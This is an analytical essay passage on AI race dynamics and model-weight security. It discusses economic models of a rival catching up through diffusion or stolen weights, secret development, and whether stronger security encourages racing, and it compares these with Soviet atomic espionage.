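
A rival can stay close without stealing again if it keeps learning from the leader. Gan's model describes this with one equation. Let A be the leader's capability and B the rival's. While the rival is behind, its capability grows at the rate

dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (A − B)

The first term is the rival's own research. It starts at speed a, rises at the rate γ as the rival adds computing power, and rises further as better AI makes research more productive. φ measures this last effect. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the rival from the leader. It closes a share δ of the gap each month, so the amount it adds approaches zero as the rival catches up.

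Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month, so diffusion accounts for 81% of the rival's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. It follows from the assumed six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, the share would be 58% in a simpler version with constant research speeds.

In that simpler version, the catch-up time after the leader stops at a gap G is

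T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

For a rival six months behind, cutting diffusion by 10% and cutting the rival's own research by 10% each add about 0.6 months to T. A leader can therefore gain about as much from guarding its insights as from a government policy that slows the rival's research by the same percentage. In the full model, cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving diffusion adds about twice as much.

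Slowing diffusion helps a leader that keeps going more than one that stops. The lead of a leader that keeps going tends towards the size at which diffusion lets the rival move as fast as the leader. With constant speeds, halving the diffusion rate δ eventually doubles the lead from six months of progress to 12, and after a year the lead is about nine months. But a rival with enough chips does not need diffusion to catch a leader that stops. Gan finds that a rival six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months without it.

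The equation has no term for stolen weights, which would immediately raise B to A's level. With one such jump added to the simpler version, the leader regains half of its six-month lead in a little over five months, assuming the thief can fully use the model and never steals another.

| Time since the theft | Lead, with normal diffusion | Lead, with diffusion halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 months | 2.2 months |
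| 6 months | 3.3 months | 3.9 months |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |

Guarding insights makes little difference in the first months after a theft, because the rival has little left to learn from the leader. The leader's own research speed matters much more. A leader that discovers a theft should therefore secure its next model first and continue its research, since a long pause would let the rival use the stolen model to catch up or take the lead.

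### Models that rivals cannot see

If a leader keeps its newest model inside the company, rivals can't distil it as easily, but they also have to guess how far ahead the leader is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how this uncertainty affects two firms that would both be better off slowing down.

Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety research advances. Each firm keeps pacing because if it races, the other will race too.

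In one version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag L, when the other deploys its AI. A firm that races in secret gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react, where g is the pace of safe development as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, a six-month lag gives the racing firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

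When the danger of racing is low, the firms don't pace themselves, however short the lag. When the danger is high enough, they can pace themselves however long the lag. In between, they do so only if the lag is below some limit. The model has no calendar dates, so it can't be used to tell whether that limit is two weeks or a year.

A developer can use an AI model internally for research from the first day, so racing in secret is probably more rewarding in reality than in the theoretical model, where a hidden AI model earns nothing until the firm deploys it. Holding a model back can therefore protect the leader from distillation while making rivals less willing to slow down.

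The economists Fudenberg and Koh suggest revealing internal progress through outside evaluators such as METR. This would show rivals how capable the hidden model is without letting them train on its answers or creating another copy for thieves to steal. They think their results might also apply to competition between America and China, but there each side would have to trust the evaluator and believe it had seen the best model.

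### How rivals respond to hardening

If a rival learns that the leader's weights will soon be much safer, it has a reason to steal them immediately. The poorly secured leader, with an h of 0.5 and a T of 8 months, has 1.96 months of exclusive use if it does nothing. Suppose it can cut h to 0.05 with a programme that runs alongside its other work.

| Hardening programme | Rival does not react | Rival doubles the hazard until the programme ends |
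|---|---|---|
| Takes three months | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| Takes one month | 4.4 months | 2.8 months |

A slow programme can leave the leader worse off than no programme if it provokes enough early theft attempts, but a fast one is worthwhile even if the rival doubles its effort in response. The assumption that the rival would double its effort may be too pessimistic. A state that is already trying hard cannot easily do so, and recruiting an insider can take longer than the programme does.

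But rivals can often read the timetable. Anthropic announced its delay and the month it expected to resume, and the SL5 Task Force published its target date. A leader could tell the public what it has already finished and share future dates only with its government and auditors. Outsiders would then find it harder to hold the company to its plans, which matters because companies have dropped safety promises before.

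A rival that loses one route can also switch to another, as Z.ai did when Claude Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its copying. A state might turn from theft to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a country afraid of falling permanently behind would consider sabotaging the leader's data centres or even attacking them. Having a copy of the leader's model might ease that fear, so better weight security could make sabotage or an attack more tempting. Nobody knows how strong this effect is. *AI 2027* assumes that each side's sabotage roughly cancels out the other's, but describes this assumption as uncertain.

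The rival may also spend more on its own research. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind could offset a 10% cut in diffusion by speeding up its own research by about 10%, which takes about 21% more computing power. Only a rival with spare chips can do this. Weight security and limits on chip exports therefore reinforce each other, because export limits make it harder for a rival to make up for blocked thefts with its own research, and weight security makes it harder to steal a model that the rival lacks the chips to train.

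### Does better security encourage racing?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that securing AI companies could make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AI as capable as people could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. The real world is between these two cases, and each improvement in security moves it closer to the second.

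A formal model gives the argument some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner's advantage is smaller, less fear of losing control is needed to make a mutual pause stable. The model does not include theft, but a winner whose weights are soon stolen presumably has a smaller advantage.

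Theft also narrows the gap between the two states, which in the same model encourages racing. Racing is most attractive when the states are nearly level, because either could win by cutting corners. Weak security also makes the prize smaller, which discourages racing. Which effect is larger depends on how much the gap and the prize each shrink, and the model alone cannot settle that.

The post raises a difficulty for its own argument. If theft removed the reward for building advanced AI, investors should have refused to pay for it while security was weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The likely explanation is that the main threat to the weights comes from states, which would not take over the developer's customers. A company could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence agency and still earn most of the revenue it expected, so better security adds little to its commercial reasons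 for racing. The argument applies more strongly to governments, which care about the strategic lead that theft would end.

Timing weakens it even there. A government that discovers the theft of a powerful model will probably impose strict security. Winning then becomes more valuable, because later models are safe from theft, but the rival is close behind. A country that secures its weights before a theft has the same protection and a longer lead, which it can use to work on safety or to negotiate. It might also use the lead to move further ahead, so security makes restraint easier but doesn't ensure it.

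Research on other kinds of races is divided on whether a narrower gap between competitors is more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects and are close together. Spying tends to increase all three. The essay also cites a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a narrower gap can be safer, because a hostile laggard that is far behind takes extreme risks when it has no other chance of winning. It concludes that spying probably adds more danger by creating hostility than it removes by narrowing the gap.

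Theft gives each side knowledge of what the other has, a benefit both might want to keep. A rival that can inspect the leader's model has less reason to imagine something worse. But the rival can learn the same thing from evaluators or limited access, without getting a file it can run and improve, so this benefit is a poor reason to leave the weights exposed.

### What atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

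The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted just over four years, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Soviet spies shortened it by passing about 10,000 pages of technical material out of the Manhattan Project. The first Soviet bomb was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki (Fortune, 2023).

Historians disagree about how much time this saved. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language study of the Soviet programme, thought that spying saved the Soviet Union roughly two to three years, since it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. In a summary of his view, Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) says more loosely that stolen secrets saved "months or even years".

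Other estimates concern only Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviets a sketch of the American bomb. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a later estimate of six months to two years.

If Holloway is right, the monopoly would have lasted six or seven years without spies, and the spies shortened it by a third to about two fifths. If Fuchs saved the Soviets only six months and the other spies saved them nothing, espionage shortened it by about a ninth. Even by the largest of these estimates, the Soviets would have caught up by themselves within a few years, because they had strong physicists and engineers. They also learned from the Americans' official account of the project, published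 days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved the Soviet Union any time, because its scientists laboriously checked and adapted everything they received. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this is too sceptical, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Gordin accepts that the stolen material removed much uncertainty. Two spies had independently supplied the same bomb design, which reassured people who had reason to expect execution if the first test failed.

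Greater certainty can change what a rival does as well as when it catches up. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He supported it in 1950, partly because he believed his own bomb would deter the Americans. Without the spies, the war might have come later or not at all. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West, by contrast, was not inclined to use its lead for risky expansion or preventive war.

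Spying also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of uranium ore. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore, which made it slow and expensive for the Soviets to produce enough material for the simplest kind of bomb. The stolen design was for a more complicated plutonium bomb, and the Soviets could make plutonium from poorer ore. In AI, the similar shortage may be of chips. A rival that cannot buy enough chips has the most to gain from algorithmic insights that reduce the computing power it needs, so leaked research could partly offset export limits.

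American forecasts overestimated the country's lead over the Soviet Union. In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today, but the Soviets tested one four months before 1950. An AI leader that estimates its lead from what its rival could do alone may make the same mistake.

The comparison fits stolen insights better than stolen weights. The Soviets had the secrets of the bomb by the end of the war but still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build a weapon, and that delay gave the Americans most of their monopoly. Weights are closer to the finished bomb than to its design, and a thief who already has the chips could probably run the model within weeks.
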